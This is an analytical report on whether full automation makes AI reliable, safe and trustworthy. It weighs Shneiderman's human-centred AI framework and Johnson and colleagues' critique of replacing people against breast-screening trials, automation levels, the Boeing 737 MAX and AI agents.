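# Whether full automation makes AI trustworthy, reliable or safe, and the case for human-centred design

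## What do full automation and human-centred AI mean?

Full automation means that a system makes and carries out a decision with no person approving it or able to change it in time. Human-centred AI is a design approach that uses AI to extend what people can do while they keep control of goals and important decisions. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, gives the usual formula that AI should augment and empower people rather than harm or replace them. Some engineers hope to make AI dependable by removing people, and their errors, from decisions. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, and Matthew Johnson with colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) reply that removing people does not guarantee dependable AI and that algorithms should support human decisions.

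### One mammogram, read three ways

Breast screening illustrates the choices. A woman with no symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of her breasts, and the screening programme has to decide whether to recall her for further tests. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, a further discussion usually settles whether to recall her, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In this arrangement, people make the decision without AI.

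Radiologists can also read with AI advice. In PRAIM, a German study, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read 260,739 mammograms with AI support. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group, and recalled slightly fewer women, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Radiologists did the reading in both groups, but they chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

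In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that closes a breast screening case by itself. The AI reports the scans it classifies as clearly normal, and no radiologist looks at them. Every other scan still goes to at least one radiologist, so the AI acts alone on only part of the work.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have ranked such arrangements since the 1970s. The best-known scale, which has ten levels, first appeared in Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The right-hand column applies each level to the scan.

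| Level | What the computer does | In breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | A radiologist reads the scan unaided |
| 2 | Offers every option | Software lists all possible next steps |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software leaves two: recall, or repeat the X-ray |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software recommends a recall |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The recall letter goes out once a radiologist agrees |
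| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | The letter goes out tomorrow unless a radiologist stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out and the radiologist gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The radiologist can look the case up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The radiologist hears of some cases |
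| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The radiologist has no part in it |

Full automation, as defined above, begins at about level 7. The levels from there up differ only in what people find out. The boundary between levels 6 and 7 is not sharp, however. A ten-second veto at level 6 over a queue of several hundred scans gives nobody a real chance to object, while a level 7 notice that arrives before the post leaves still lets someone stop a letter, much as a veto would.

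A single number also describes the automation of a whole job poorly, so in 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. As Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, a machine may gather all the information while a person does all the analysis.

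A Swedish trial with 105,934 women tested a way of dividing breast screening work between AI and radiologists. For about half of the women, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read scans that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The risk scoring and the choice of how many radiologists would read each scan were fully automatic, but radiologists still read the scans. Interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, as reported in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.65 to 1.18, includes 1, which means no difference.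 The trial supports the view that this division of labour is no worse than double reading, but it does not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline.

Mammography products have gone through the same stages. According to Vara, the tools of the early 2000s marked a region for the radiologist to inspect, and later ones also judged how suspicious the finding was. Vara's new product takes over the decision and the report. Holmberg and colleagues think designers often automate analysis when they only mean to support it, because a radiologist who is given a finished verdict checks that reading instead of making their own.

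Researchers have never agreed on how far to rely on the levels. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Shneiderman objects that the scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and Johnson and colleagues object that it leaves out how people and machines depend on each other. This report uses the levels only as a convenient shorthand for who does what.

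### The levels for cars

Cars have their own scale, from 0 to 5, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A car with automatic emergency braking can still be level 0, because momentary help does not count. A level 1 system either steers or controls speed and a level 2 system does both, but the driver must watch the road and supervise throughout. From level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is on. The person in a level 3 car may stop watching but must take over promptly when prompted or when something in the car obviously breaks. A level 4 system handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, and anyone on board is a passenger.

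Levels 1 to 4 apply only within the system's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and cases for which its makers designed and tested it. A level 5 car has no such limit and can go wherever an ordinary driver could.

A high automation level is not evidence of safety. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they intended the system to do, and SAE International says no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks are at level 4 and have run for decades, but driving a level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder task. SAE International rejects the idea that level 4 is "better" than level 2, or that a level implies any judgment of performance.

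### What is left for the person to do

People can oversee an automated system in several ways. With an AI system that writes radiology reports, a radiologist may approve each report before it goes out, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Alternatively, the reports may go out by default while a radiologist watches and can stop one, which is called having a human on the loop. Or nobody may check the reports until months later, when an auditor compares them with the cancers that have since been found.

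All of these are forms of human oversight. Human control is narrower because it requires a real ability to direct, change or stop what the system does. The person who approves and the person who watches may have that ability if they also have the time, information and skill. An audit comes too late to help the woman whose tumour the software missed, though it may protect later patients. Level 3 driving involves another role, in which the person need not watch but must be ready to take over at short notice.

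Supervision consists of planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience, according to a text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). A hospital that audits its software once a year learns from experience but has almost no chance to intervene.

A fully automated system can therefore still have human oversight. Vara, for example, monitors each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when these move outside set limits. Much of this monitoring is automatic, so it is debatable how far it counts as *human* oversight.

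The product is fully automated for the scans it clears, but whether it is human-centred is harder to settle. Defenders can argue that it gives radiologists more time for the cases that need their judgement, while critics can argue that it replaces them on all the others. Much depends on which decisions count as important, and telling a woman that her scan is clear is an important one if that is wrong.

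### Reliability, safety and trustworthiness

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under stated conditions. Safety means keeping the risk of serious harm acceptably low, including when something fails. A system is trustworthy if good evidence justifies trusting it, though people often trust systems that are not trustworthy. By these definitions, a system can have one quality and lack another. Shneiderman ties each quality to particular engineering, management and oversight practices.

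A reliable system can still be harmful. A land mine that goes off every time someone steps on it is reliable and as harmful as its makers intended. Scan software may meet its specification perfectly and still do damage because nobody thought to include a rare type of tumour in it. Conversely, a car that pulls over whenever its sensor readings are uncertain may be fairly safe but too unreliable for commuting.

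Accuracy alone does not make an AI system trustworthy either. Suppose a company sells software that reads scans as accurately as the best radiologists, but the company keeps no records and lets no outsider test the software. When it misses a tumour, nobody can find out why and nobody is held responsible. Patients therefore have no good grounds for relying on it, despite its accuracy.

Google Flu Trends, a system for predicting flu outbreaks, did well at first, which gave health officials a reason to trust it. Then search algorithms and people's behaviour changed in ways its programmers had not anticipated, its predictions became inaccurate, and Google withdrew it. Its early success was good evidence of its reliability only under the original conditions.

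Vara's certificate raises the same issue in a milder form. PRAIM, the largest published study behind it, tested radiologists reading with AI, not AI clearing scans alone. The software may well be reliable and safe in this new role, but a screening programme needs evidence about that role to know whether the software is trustworthy.

### The hope, and three claims

People who favour full automation have good reasons. Radiologists are scarce, and European screening programmes have two of them read every image although around 97% of the images are normal. People are slow and expensive, they get tired when software does not, and two competent readers can disagree about the same scan. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one system that, reading alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It also cites a review of sixteen studies in which AI generally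 caught more cancers than radiologists did, with slightly more false alarms, although the two performed about equally on real consecutive screening cases.

Supporters of self-driving cars want to prevent the crashes that human error causes. Some decisions also have to happen faster than a person can act, such as when to inflate an airbag. Shneiderman accepts full computer control in such cases, and he also grants that too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes.

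These reasons support some conclusions much better than others. The boldest is that full automation *guarantees* reliability, safety or trustworthiness, and one well-documented failure is enough to refute it. A far more modest claim is that full automation *sometimes* improves these qualities, in some jobs and under some conditions. One real success is enough to confirm this, and the useful work is finding out what the conditions are. Defenders of human involvement can also overreach by claiming that it *always* improves matters. A single case in which people made a good system worse would refute them.

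The debate goes wrong when people treat evidence about one of these claims as evidence about another. Evidence that automation does not guarantee trustworthiness, reliability or safety does not show that a person should approve every decision. And a system that people made worse may still be unsafe without them.

Even the modest claim needs care about what improved and why. In a Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, software set aside low-risk mammograms, which radiologists then did not read. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. Recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to pass the trial's test for being no worse than before. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who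 had cancer held steady. The extra recalls therefore found more cancers but also produced more false alarms.

The extra cancers must have been found in the third or so of scans that radiologists read with AI support, because people whose scans the software sets aside as low-risk are not called back for tests. The fully automatic part of the arrangement only saved the radiologists time.

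## Why does Shneiderman want high automation and high human control together?

In the Spanish trial, software dealt with some scans and radiologists read the others. Shneiderman looks for a division within a single job, in which the machine does a great deal and a person still directs it. In his 2020 paper, he argues that such arrangements are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, and that designers overlook them because they think of automation as a single scale on which more automation means less human control.

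### From one line to two axes

Shneiderman objects that Sheridan and Verplank's scale makes more automation look like less control, and he makes the same objection to the levels of automation for cars. He admits that his own textbook also drew the choice between automation and human control as a single line.

Shneiderman replaces the single line from human control to full automation with a chart. Automation runs from low to high along one axis and human control along the other, so a design can be high on both. One of his examples is the phone camera. Software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaky hands and difficult light. The photographer chooses the scene and the moment, sees the picture on the screen before taking it, and can touch the screen to move the focus from a nearby bush to the person behind it. Without the automation, the photographer would have more work and hardly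 any more control over the picture.

The camera works this way because people care about some parts of a job far more than others. Shneiderman calls this shared control in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) and adds the example of satellite navigation. The driver sets the destination and departure time, the software proposes routes based on traffic, and the driver picks the faster or the prettier one.

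A defender of the levels could fairly reply, though, that the old trade-off remains for any single decision, since either the camera or the photographer picks the focus point. The chart shows that a product made of many decisions can leave the important ones to people, but not that one decision can be both fully automatic and under someone's control. Vara's screening software raises this difficulty because clearing a scan is one decision, which either a person or the software must make.

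### The quadrants and the danger zones

Shneiderman accepts high automation with low human control in some systems, such as airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, because they have to act before a person could. Failure in these devices is so serious that he asks for very careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. He puts well-understood, predictable tasks, such as changing gear in an automatic car, in the same group.

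Piano playing, cycling, baking and playing with children combine high human control with low automation. People do these things because they enjoy doing them and getting better at them, and a machine that played the piano for them would take away that enjoyment.

Clocks, mousetraps and land mines all have low automation and low human control, so you can't tell how much harm a design could do from those two levels alone.

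Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control, especially for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. Elevators and cameras have both. In an elevator, the passenger chooses the floor, while algorithms coordinate several cars and the doors open only at a landing. Triply redundant safety systems stop the car from falling even if a cable breaks, and firefighters can take over the controls.

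At the edges of the chart he marks two danger zones. One is excessive automation, for which his main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The other is excessive human control, which engineers already guard against in many ways:

- Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test.
- Train control systems stop drivers from taking curves too fast.
- Pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.
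- A self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F.

Each of these devices takes a choice away from a person, and Shneiderman approves of them all. He finds other cases harder. In 2022 he left open whether cars should prevent drivers from going more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. This would save many lives, but it would also slow a parent racing to hospital with an injured child.

### Four ways to relieve pain

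The most detailed example in the 2020 paper is a device that gives pain medicine to patients who are recovering from surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice. Shneiderman sketches a design of the device for each quadrant.

| Design | What the patient does | What the machine does | What the hospital control centre does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drip: low automation, low control | Receives the medicine | Delivers a fixed amount regularly | Nothing |
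| Automatic pump: high automation, low control | Receives the medicine | Chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors | Nothing |
| Patient-triggered pump: low automation, high control | Squeezes a trigger to get a dose | Enforces a wait between doses, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and a limit on the total over 1 to 4 hours | Nothing |
| Combined pump: high automation, high control | Squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and can find out why there are limits | Chooses a suitable dose from data on the patient and the disease, and prevents an overdose | Monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with power and other failures, reviews the records and collects data for the next model |

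The automatic pump's sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient knows that but cannot work out a safe dose. The combined pump uses both kinds of knowledge. This is the best argument for Shneiderman's favoured quadrant, because it shows that a person's control improves the result when the person has information the machine cannot get. By the same reasoning, that control adds much less when the machine already has all the relevant information.

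Shneiderman's comparison of the pumps has two weak points. The patient has less control over the size of the dose with the combined pump than with the patient-triggered one, because software now chooses it. Some of the human control that Shneiderman rates as high also belongs to staff in the control centre, and a patient whose request the pump refuses gains little from staff being able to see the refusal. The chart has only one axis for human control, so it does not separate the patient's control from the hospital's.

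Shneiderman's evidence is also weak. He cites clinical work from 2001 for the view that patient-controlled pumps relieve pain safely and effectively when well designed and managed, though they cause problems with young and old patients. He gives no trial results for the combined pump, so his claim that it is better is a reasonable prediction that he has not tested.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both carried MCAS, software meant to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The roboticist Angelique Taylor describes the crashes in "AI Designed With Humans in Mind", her review of Shneiderman's 2022 book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A faulty sensor fed wrong readings to MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The pilots may not have known that the system existed.

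Shneiderman blames a series of design decisions. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, so one fault could give it a false reading. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override.

Pilots were at the controls of the Boeing aircraft in both accidents, but they lacked the knowledge they needed to exercise real control. The case therefore counts against the view that either automation or a person on board guarantees safety.

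The two crashes are weaker evidence that more human control is the solution. Shneiderman attributes them to excessive automation, but an engineer could just as well attribute them to bad automation. A trained crew with a clear override might have saved both planes, but so might a second sensor and software that shut itself off whenever the two readings disagreed, which would have required nothing from the pilots.

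His interface principles do deal directly with the missing manual pages. He calls them the Prometheus Principles, after the god who gave people fire, and they ask for:

- consistent interfaces, so that people can form, express and revise their intentions
- a continuous display of the objects and actions that matter
- rapid, incremental and reversible actions
- feedback on every action
- indicators of progress
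- a report when the job is complete

An ordinary elevator follows most of these principles. The button lights up when someone presses it, a display shows which floor the car has reached, and a tone sounds when it arrives. By contrast, MCAS acted on the aircraft without the crew knowing what it was.

### Where the three qualities come from

Shneiderman asks for more than good interfaces, and he does not expect the operator alone to make a system reliable, safe or trustworthy.

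Shneiderman argues that reliability comes from technical practices. Engineers test a system against accepted benchmarks, keep checking the quality of its data as conditions change, and record what it does so that they can study failures and near misses. His model for this record is the flight data recorder, and in a 2021 essay, *Human-Centered AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, he proposed an equivalent for every robot.

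Shneiderman argues that safety comes from management culture. Leaders commit to safety and fund it, staff feel free to report problems, internal boards review failures and near misses, and the company publishes its failures.

Trustworthiness comes from independent oversight. Regulators, standards bodies, product certifiers, accounting firms and insurers can examine a system from outside, and insurers also pay when it fails. Shneiderman later expanded the whole scheme into fifteen recommendations for software teams, managers and outside overseers.

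None of these practices depends on whether an operator approves each action. Neither keeping nor removing the operator gives a company test data, a habit of reporting near misses or an outside auditor. A pacemaker manufacturer can have all three, though nobody operates the device from moment to moment, and Shneiderman accepts that proven designs can earn the label "reliable, safe and trustworthy" with little human supervision. Outside oversight can also fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which he names among the bodies that build trust, certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

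If testing, management and oversight produce the three qualities, it is not clear how much a high position on the chart's control axis adds. The pain pump example has the same problem. Shneiderman connects only the combined pump to a control centre with staff, records and a plan for improvement, but a hospital could monitor the automatic pump in the same way. If the combined pump did better in practice, nobody could tell whether the trigger or the control centre was responsible.

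### Could anyone show that the framework is wrong?

Shneiderman writes that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and automation. Until they do, people have to place systems on the chart by judgement, and their judgements differ. Shneiderman says spell checkers are carefully designed to preserve the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on collaboration between people and AI, puts a word processor with a spell checker at low automation and low control. He describes surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control, while Taylor places them at high control and low automation. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines excessive autonomy as any combination of high autonomy and low human control. Taken literally, that definition would include airbags, which Shneiderman accepts.

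The elevator is a more serious problem for him. An elevator passenger controls little beyond the choice of floor. If that counts as high human control, then so should naming a destination in a driverless taxi. Yet Shneiderman judged that the self-driving cars of 2020 had inadequate human control. The difference seems to be that an elevator in its shaft meets almost no surprises, whereas a taxi meets snow, roadworks and police officers. Shneiderman more or less concedes this when he says that standard conditions, such as elevator shafts, allow greater computer control. If so, the predictability of the operating conditions matters at least as much as how much control the user has.

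One good camera proves that a product can combine high automation with high human control, so evidence can't refute that claim. The claim that such products are *more likely* to be reliable, safe and trustworthy has to be tested by comparing them with other products, but Shneiderman's 2020 paper offers selected cases instead. Its successes are mostly mature products such as thermostats, cameras and household appliances. His 2021 essay lists the failures of what he calls an autonomy-first approach: stock market flash crashes, missile systems that failed in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars, and the 737 MAX.

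Shneiderman's framework permits full automation for tasks that need rapid action or are well understood. When full automation works, as in a pacemaker, he can say the task was one of these, and when it fails, he can call the automation excessive. Unless somebody decides how much automation is excessive for a given task before the results are in, no outcome could count against him.

This is a defect by his own standard. In the 2021 essay he criticises AI researchers for a rationalist faith in elegant algorithms and sides with empiricists, who observe people at work and revise their beliefs. To test the chart, independent judges could rate the four pain pumps for automation and control in advance, hospitals could give all four the same monitoring, and researchers could compare overdoses and pain scores. If the automatic pump did as well as the combined one, the chart's prediction would be wrong.

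Some of his narrower claims can already be tested. In 2022 he wrote that a car needs full human control when emergency vehicles are on the road, because those vehicles behave unpredictably and the police may give hand signals or spoken commands. A driverless fleet that handled such encounters safely would show that he was wrong.

Other researchers have tried to make the idea more precise. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) also uses two axes, but they measure how much people depend on AI for their decisions and how much friction they meet, meaning features that make them stop and judge an answer before accepting it. On this account, commercial AI products normally combine high dependence with low friction, and the goal is high dependence with high friction. Friction is probably easier to measure than control, since a researcher can count the steps that a design forces on people. But a design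 can have plenty of friction and give people no control, as when a clerk has to tick five boxes before accepting a verdict that nobody will let them change.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accepts that high automation and high control are compatible, but describes Shneiderman's framework as programmatic and tries to supply the missing account of the process. That description seems fair, because the framework recommends a direction for designers but leaves most of the work of explaining when that direction helps still to be done.

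### Objections to the book

Shneiderman's 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, expands the framework and responds to some of its critics. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), each of its five parts ends with a "skeptic's corner", where he sets out objections to what he has just argued. The reviewer reads the goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. This is clearer than the 2020 wording, though it assumes that people supervise well.

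The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) discusses two objections to human control. People make many mistakes, so giving them the last word may make things worse, and few users will learn or use the controls. Shneiderman answers that well-designed interfaces can deal with both problems, and that experience shows controls to start, steer and override a system can make it safer. That is plausible for the products he has in mind, but it depends on good design, and many of the systems people work with are not well designed.

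Taylor, who designs hospital robots and agrees with much of the book, says human-centred design requires engineers, designers, policymakers and managers to work together and takes time that private companies often lack. A cheaper product with less human control may reach the market first.

Another criticism concerns people who have no controls. In *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of replies in Issues in Science and Technology, three academics accept Shneiderman's priority for humans but want to put human values first, which means involving people other than the users. The pain patient holds a trigger, but a woman whose mammogram is read in a screening programme has no control over the software, however much the radiologist has. A design can therefore combine high automation with high human control and still leave out the person with the most at stake.

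### When there is no time

One objection to high human control is that some jobs are too fast for it. Shneiderman's 2020 paper puts such jobs in their own quadrant. His 2022 essay gives a better answer, which he calls time frames of control. A machine can have control for the next second while people keep it over the next hour or month.

He illustrates this with an airliner. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, and ground controllers and airline managers decide on speeds, altitudes and changes of plan hour by hour. Each week the airline's managers use recorded engine data to decide on maintenance. NASA's Mars rovers similarly steer around obstacles on their own, while staff on Earth choose where to explore and deal with breakdowns.

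Control can also change over the years. Early automatic gearboxes performed poorly and needed decades of refinement before they generally changed gear better than drivers. Drivers can still take over the gears on a steep hill or an icy road. On this view, a technology should become highly automated only after it has been improved through experience.

Time frames make the framework much easier to defend, but they also make it less demanding. The airline manager who reviews engine data on Friday cannot help the passengers who flew on Tuesday, when the engine control was fully automatic. If this oversight after the fact counts as high human control, then there is a good case that Vara's screening software, which is monitored at each site, has it too. Shneiderman and the supporters of careful automation would then disagree much less than they first appear to.

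In 2020 Shneiderman listed defensive weapons among the systems that leave no time for human intervention, but a year later he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. For systems that act too fast for a person to intervene, he advises "great care and constant review of performance", according to The Next Web, though the makers of most automated systems would say they already do this.

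### What Shneiderman says about AI agents

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps on someone's behalf, and they fit badly with the idea of a person being in control. Shneiderman has argued about them for almost thirty years. In his 1997 public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, he argued for software that people could understand and steer, while she wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew the user's interests.

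His view has barely changed. At a conference on information retrieval in March 2026 he called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed", according to Shah and White (2026), in *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*. A week later, in the *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), an email to his discussion group, he wrote that people have goals and intentions, while a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He uses "supertool" to mean software that greatly extends what its user can do. He thinks that the word "agent" raises computers to the level of humans and causes many misconceptions.

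Shneiderman proposes adding control panels to chatbots. People would still begin by typing a request, but buttons, menus and sliders would then show them other possibilities and let them refine the result. He points out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users do not know about. Recognising an option on the screen is easier than remembering that it exists, so he expects a visible panel to lead people to attempt more ambitious tasks. This would be fairly simple to test, but he reports no trial.

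Chirag Shah, one of the conference's chairs, agreed with most of this but objected to the phrase "just a tool". Shah thinks that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, weaken their wish to learn, and blur who is accountable, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. If Shah is right, control panels alone will not solve the problem, since people can have every control and still trust the system's output too readily.

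The proposal also concerns the moment when a person makes a request, after which an agent may work unattended for hours. Ryen White, the conference's other chair, raised such long tasks with Shneiderman after the talk. According to *エージェント時代の体験設計*, by the consultancy Cognizant, the AI company Anthropic found in February 2026 that experienced users stop approving each of an agent's actions and instead watch and step in when necessary. Anthropic concluded that requiring approval of every action creates friction without adding value.

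Shneiderman's ideas can be extended to AI agents. Time frames of control would let a person set the goal and the limits, leave the agent to work within them, and check a record afterwards. His interface principles are harder to satisfy because they call for reversible actions, and nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent or undo a promise it has made to a customer. Cognizant recommends that agents do harmless, reversible work alone and wait for approval before signing a contract or making an irreversible payment. This would keep people in control of the decisions where mistakes are most serious, but somebody must work out in advance which ones those are.

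Maes remains an optimist. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers recalls a 1995 interview in which Maes predicted that people would ask who was responsible for an agent's actions, but was sure they would be unable to live without agents. Maes and Shneiderman were due to resume their debate on 4 November 2026 in Detroit, at the user-interface conference UIST. According to the programme, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), neither has won so far. Visible controls became the basis of touchscreens and creative tools, and agents became common under other names, such as recommender systems.

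The case for leaving more to people also has support outside computer science. The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that AI research devotes too much effort to replacing human labour and too little to extending it. They grant that automation is sometimes good, and object mainly to the assumption that AI must develop towards automation.

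## Why do Johnson and colleagues reject replacement as the goal?

Shneiderman's chart has a place for machines that act with nobody in control, and he mainly disputes how many jobs belong there. Matthew Johnson, a researcher at IHMC and a retired naval aviator, questions why designers want to remove people at all. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Alonso Vera of NASA's Ames Research Center (2019) trace the wish to the idea that people are the weak part of many systems because they cost money, cause accidents and have limited abilities. They accept all of this, but they give four reasons for rejecting the conclusion that removing people also removes the problems.

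### Real people and imaginary machines

Supporters of self-driving cars often compare the roughly 35,000 deaths on American roads each year with a car that never crashes, a comparison Johnson and Vera reject because nothing measures up to perfection. Real self-driving cars will crash too, and only their actual crash rate can show whether they are safer than human drivers.

This is a rule of fair comparison, so it holds however good machines become. It also applies to people who defend human involvement, who should not compare a real AI system with an imaginary supervisor who is always alert and well informed. The rule requires only data, so this objection to a driverless fleet no longer applies once the fleet has a long record.

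They also argue that test results can mislead people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that when people hear that a machine has performed a task, they assume it has all the abilities a person would need to do it. Johnson and Vera's example is a boast that Google's cars had driven more than a million miles since 2009 with 16 accidents, none of them the car's fault. The boast left out the kind of driving involved and the safety drivers, who sat in every car and took over fairly often.

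California made companies report those takeovers. On average a test car went 695 miles between them, and the best company's cars went 5,128. Most takeovers were precautions, but as of 2017 the best company's cars needed one to prevent an accident about every 50,000 miles, while human drivers had an injury accident roughly every 1.5 million miles. Johnson and Vera concluded that self-driving cars were still 10 to 100 times worse than people.

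That comparison probably overstates how much worse the cars did than human drivers, because the takeovers prevented accidents of any kind, including scraped bumpers, while the figure for human drivers counts only accidents that injured someone. The figures are also out of date, as Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since sold rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. But the warning still holds, because a million miles with a safety driver is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be without one.

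### The work that remains

Johnson and Vera's third argument is that machines rarely just replace people. The people who remain get new work, such as setting goals, watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. Engineers often assume that a machine can take over one person's task without changing the rest of the work, an assumption researchers call the substitution myth.

Johnson and Vera's main example is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, a small warship that was supposed more or less to sail itself.

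| | Littoral combat ship | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | About 55, against a target of 45 | About three times as many on a slightly larger frigate |
| Training | 18 months | 6 months for other crews |
| Average age of crew | 30 | 21 across the Navy's ships |
| Mission goals achieved | About a third of a frigate's | |

The Navy got its smaller crew, but a third of the sailors achieved a third of the goals, so each sailor achieved about as much as before and needed three times the training. Johnson and Vera say the automation worked as promised, but the designers went wrong by leaving the crew out of their plans. One ship is weak evidence for this, since other features of its design may also have limited what it could do.

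A related claim, known as the "law of stretched systems", is that organisations use every improvement to demand more and faster work, so workloads never fall. In the Spanish screening trial, radiologists' workload fell by almost two thirds, so this is not strictly a law, though hospitals may yet fill the freed time with more work.

Better technology does not weaken the argument that automation changes people's work, as long as people still do part of the job. It matters much less when nobody else's work depends on how a task gets done.

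### The accidents that pilots prevent

Human error contributes to more than 80% of commercial airline accidents, but Johnson and Vera argue that this doesn't justify removing pilots, because accident statistics leave out the times when pilots saved the flight. In a 2013 study of flight-deck automation, pilots reported dealing with a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Johnson and Vera estimate that if even one in ten thousand of those situations had become an accident, there would be an accident every day. That rate is one flight in 50,000, and the world's airlines fly more than 50,000 flights a day.

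However, the one-in-ten-thousand figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The automation may also have created some of the situations that pilots rescue. Johnson and Vera themselves say that accidents often happen when pilots cannot resolve a problem with the onboard automation. The figures therefore don't show how a plane would perform without pilots.

The reasoning is sound for any technology, though, because the effect of removing a person depends on the errors they catch as well as the ones they make. As machines improve, only the number of errors of each kind changes.

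### What a machine can do and what it may do

Johnson had made parts of this case earlier in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), written with two IHMC colleagues and David Woods of Ohio State University. The paper distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage a task without help, and self-directedness is its freedom to act without outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other.

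| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in situations it cannot handle | Good balance, but people may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do most of the work | Under-reliance: people stop the machine from doing what it does well |

NASA's early Mars rovers illustrate under-reliance. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them in detail.

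Vara's certificate increased its software's self-directedness but not its self-sufficiency. If the software is worse at clearing scans alone than its makers believe, the certificate encourages over-trust. If it is as good as they believe, a programme that still requires two radiologists relies on it too little.

This distinction does not depend on how advanced the technology is. Engineers can make a machine more capable, but people still have to decide how much freedom it gets. The distinction leaves open the hard problem of finding out what a machine can do alone before letting it try.

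### The seven myths

The same article lists seven mistaken beliefs. Three concern autonomy itself: that it is a single quantity, that levels of autonomy are a good basis for planning, and that it is a component engineers can install. Bradshaw and colleagues had support for their view of levels from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body that had urged the department in 2012 to stop debating how to define them.

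One of the other four is the substitution myth. The remaining three also bear on full automation:

- **Autonomous systems really are autonomous.** Bradshaw and colleagues reply that every machine works only within limits its designers assumed. A home thermostat runs itself very well, but it would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.
- **Full autonomy ends the need for people and machines to work together.** They compare such a machine to a colleague who does their own tasks perfectly and cannot coordinate with anyone.
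- **Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.** They think it is barely possible, and that more automation brings new skills to learn, more things to keep track of and new kinds of error.

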